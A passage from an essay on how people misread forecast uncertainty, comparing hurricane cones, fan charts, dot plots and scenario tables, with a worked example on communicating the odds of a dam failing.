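Other readers treat the edge of the cone as a limit. Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*. Only 18% answered all four true-or-false questions about the cone correctly. 48% wrongly thought the cone showed every possible path of the storm's centre, and 48% wrongly thought forecasters expected no damage outside it. Random guessing would give 50% wrong answers, so as a group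 they did little better than chance on these two questions. Some may not have been trying, since more people said they would worry most about a tropical depression than about a major hurricane.

*Final Literature Review Summary Report* cites a 2016 review of Hurricane Matthew in which many of the Weather Service's professional partners also mistook the forecast cone for the area of impact. According to Millet (2022), some people feel safer just outside the cone, and people think places along the central line are in more danger than places near it.

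People can misread the same hurricane forecast cone in opposite ways. Some focus on the line and treat the central estimate as certain, while others focus on the edge and mistake a two-in-three range for the worst case. Removing the line doesn't correct the second mistake. In 2026 the Hurricane Center began testing a cone that should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. People who treat its edge as a limit will be wrong about one storm in ten instead of one in three, though they will understand the cone no better. The wider cone will also include more people whom the storm never reaches.

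### Fans, dots and moving pictures

A fan chart like the Bank of England's plots a range of outcomes over time, and it has the same weaknesses as a hurricane cone. The darkest band looks like the forecast, and the outer edge looks like a limit, though the Bank expected the outcome to land outside the fan one time in ten. Fading the edge avoids a false boundary but makes exact odds harder to read.

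Drawing many separate paths removes both the single line and the edge, but people then focus on whichever path crosses their location. Lace Padilla and two colleagues reported in 2017 that people thought a hurricane would do more damage to an oil rig if one of the paths happened to cross it.

A probability curve is also hard to read. In 1987 Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan showed 49 people nine different displays of uncertain quantities and asked for a best estimate. When shown a probability curve, people tended to pick the peak even when the mean lay elsewhere, and marking the mean helped. The engineer's curve peaks at 2.6 years, so she should mark the five-year median on it.

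Quantile dot plots replace the curve with a few equally likely dots. With 20 dots for the dam, each represents a 5% chance. Ten lie before five years and two before 1.8 years, so the mayor can count dots to find the odds. In 2016 Matthew Kay and colleagues tested these plots on predicted bus arrivals, and people's probability estimates varied somewhat less than with smooth curves. Two years later, Michael Fernandes and others in the same group paid people according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. With 50 dots, people earned 97% of the best possible amount, five percentage points more than those who saw a single predicted time. Sentences giving one probability worked less reliably, because the results depended on which probability they gave.

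Animated displays show possible outcomes one after another, a fraction of a second apart. Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar found in 2015 that these displays greatly improved people's judgments about two or three quantities at once, such as how often one would exceed another. For a single quantity, animation was mostly no better than a still chart, so it would suit a comparison of two dams more than a forecast for one. Anyone who wants a frightening picture can also copy an extreme frame from the animation.

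### Which tests used a drastic middle

Almost all of these experiments used a mild central estimate, or none.

| Format | What people judged | Was the central estimate drastic? |
|---|---|---|
| Number with a likelihood word | Lava, floods and fires at about 20% | No, the disaster was the unlikely outcome |
| People harmed shown with people unharmed | Chance of finding ammunition, up to 10% | No |
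| Middle figure with a labelled extreme | Strength of a hurricane at landfall | Partly, since forecasters expected a tropical storm to strengthen |
| Range of climate models | Warming by 2100 | Yes, but researchers measured beliefs, not what people thought the models showed |
| Dot plots | Bus arrival times | No |
| Animated outcomes | Invented measurements | No |

Policymakers in Paris also rated the three climate displays as equally credible, even though they changed their estimates more after seeing each model separately. A display can therefore influence people more without seeming more credible. Researchers could easily add formats to an experiment on how people read a median of 65% infected, showing one group the bare figure, another the figure with odds on both sides, and a third a dot plot. Until then, the case for using these formats with dramatic medians rests on extrapolation from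 studies of buses, snow and lava.

### The dam in four formats

Suppose the engineer's press officer has written, "The dam could fail in five years." From this sentence, the mayor can't tell that five years is a median or that the figure assumes no repairs. The engineer might rewrite it in any of four ways.

A forecast can give the median and the mode together, as in "The single most likely year for the dam to fail is the third, at about 14%, but it is as likely to fail after five years as before."

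A forecast can give low, middle and high estimates together, as in "There is a one in ten chance that the dam fails within 1.8 years, an even chance that it fails within five, and a one in ten chance that it lasts more than 14."

A forecast can list scenarios with their odds, as in "The dam has a 13% chance of failing within two years, 37% between two and five, 31% between five and ten, and 19% later than that."

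A report can give a projection and a forecast together: "If nobody repairs the dam, our median time to failure is five years. Allowing for a 30% chance that the owner repairs it next month, our median is about eight."

| Format | Median taken for a worst case | Worst case taken for the forecast | Mode taken for a median or firm date | Condition overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median and mode together | Prevents | No help | Prevents | No help |
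| Low, middle and high | Prevents | Prevents | Partly | No help |
| Scenarios with odds | Partly | Prevents | Partly | No help |
| Projection and forecast | No help | No help | No help | Prevents |

The scenarios only partly help the mayor find the median, because he has to add 13 and 37 to get it. If he looks for the biggest number instead, he will expect the dam to fail between two and five years from now. The last format relies on him knowing what "median" means, and the others leave out the repair.

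A small table can combine most of the benefits:

| Chance that the dam has failed within | If nobody repairs it | Allowing for a 30% chance of repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 years (used to plan the evacuation) | 10% | 7% |
| 5 years | 50% | 35% |
| 14 years | 90% | 63% |

The right-hand column also shows that, once the engineer allows for repairs, there is a 30% chance that the dam will never fail, so she can't give a date by which it is 90% likely to have failed. A single range would hide this. The table doesn't give the most likely year of failure, so if she has published that year before, she needs to add a sentence giving it.

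No one seems to have tested a table like this one against a plain projection. Given how people reacted to Eicher's larger tables, she would be wise to put the figure that matters most to the mayor in one sentence above it.

### Labels, titles and defaults

The Hurricane Center's storm surge map colours each place by the depth of water that it has a 10% chance of exceeding, and calls this a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government uses almost the same phrase for scenarios with as little as a 1 in 20,000 chance. The American version is better because the percentile is part of the definition. It also avoids a problem that British ministers had in February 2020, when officials kept the number of deaths in their scenario fixed while the odds of reaching it rose. The Hurricane Center holds the odds at 10% and changes the depth as a storm approaches. Anyone who must keep a scenario fixed,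 perhaps because hospitals have already planned around it, should print its current probability and the date beside it.

The map can still mislead people who look at a whole city. The 10% applies to each place separately, and the storm that would flood one bay most deeply may not flood the next, so the map doesn't show the extent of any one flood.

In *Worst Case Scenarios*, Sandman advises officials to describe the likeliest case and a couple of middling ones along with the worst. He tells them to mention a disaster's odds alongside its scale: "Never say 'awful' without 'unlikely.'" He also warns against calling a moderately bad outcome the worst case, since critics will soon think of something worse. When new evidence arrives, officials should say which warning sign has appeared and which would alarm them next. For bird flu, they might say that the virus had passed between people but not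 yet efficiently.

Sandman thinks campaigners may describe a worst case as vividly as they like, as long as they don't present it as the most likely outcome. His advice needs changing when the most likely outcome is awful. An engineer whose median forecast is a disaster within five years can't honestly call it "unlikely", and if she does so from habit, her audience will take her central estimate for a worst case. She should call it "awful, and as likely as not".

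He also reports that when chemical plants told their neighbours about possible accidents and how to respond to them, the neighbours became calmer and thought an accident less likely. He gives no figures, and the plants were describing rare events, so an engineer whose median estimate is drastic shouldn't count on the same effect.

Titles and defaults deserve as much care as the numbers, because many people see nothing else. In the Florida newspapers that Broad and colleagues studied, 38% of the articles about the cone called it the "cone of probability", which may make the forecast sound more certain than "cone of uncertainty" does. *AI 2027* put its modal year in its title, and its website was later changed to show the better-known forecaster's settings first. It is safer to name the subject in the title and to show the median with its odds by default. A forecaster who publishes the mode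 should publish the median too, and give both every year so that nobody has to compare one year's mode with another year's median.

Fischhoff suggests in Issues in Science and Technology that experts at least show a draft to a few people outside the field and ask them to paraphrase it. An expert making a dramatic forecast could also ask them how likely she thinks a worse outcome is. If they answer 10% when she means 50%, she should rewrite the draft.

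### What the formats cost

The most obvious drawback of these formats is their length. "Dam could fail in five years" is six words, and an editor has little reason to replace it with a longer sentence about even odds. Eicher and colleagues cite experiments by Ian Durbach and Theodor Stewart in which full probability distributions overloaded people and led to poor decisions, while three figures worked better. So if there is room for only one more number, it should be the chance of a worse outcome.

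A forecast that leads with the average may also get less press coverage, since Juanchich's participants found the top of a range more interesting. This matters most when the forecast calls for action, because people who have never heard that a dam is at risk won't prepare to evacuate. A headline such as "Even chance that dam fails within five years" is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the median and is still short and frightening.

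Critics of numerical odds also object that they imply knowledge that nobody has. Fischhoff quotes the US intelligence community, which wrote in its 2007 report on Iraq that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". He replies that a decision-maker who gets no number will guess one, and may guess badly. This is persuasive when experts have a rough probability in mind and just dislike saying it. Fischhoff also notes that people can understand "70%" without knowing what it refers to. Many Americans are unsure whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the time, the area or the chance of any rain at the weather station, so the forecaster has to define the event as carefully as the odds.

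The objection is stronger when experts disagree about the probability itself, which is why Van Vuuren's group refused to rank its climate scenarios. Forecasters can then publish the range, as Lifland's group did when it gave 35 to 65% for AI matching top experts before 2028. Giving a range did the expert no extra harm in the flood and fire experiments, but those participants read about only one expert. A mayor who hears 20% from one engineer and 70% from another may choose the one he likes.

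No format can stop someone from deliberately misquoting an estimate. The planner's sentence "the town should be ready for the dam to fail within 1.8 years, which has a 10% chance" loses its odds if a campaigner quotes only the part before the comma. The planner can make that harder by putting the odds first: "There is a 10% chance that the dam fails within 1.8 years, so the town should be ready." The campaigner then has to delete the start of the sentence, and anyone who looks up the original will see what he removed.
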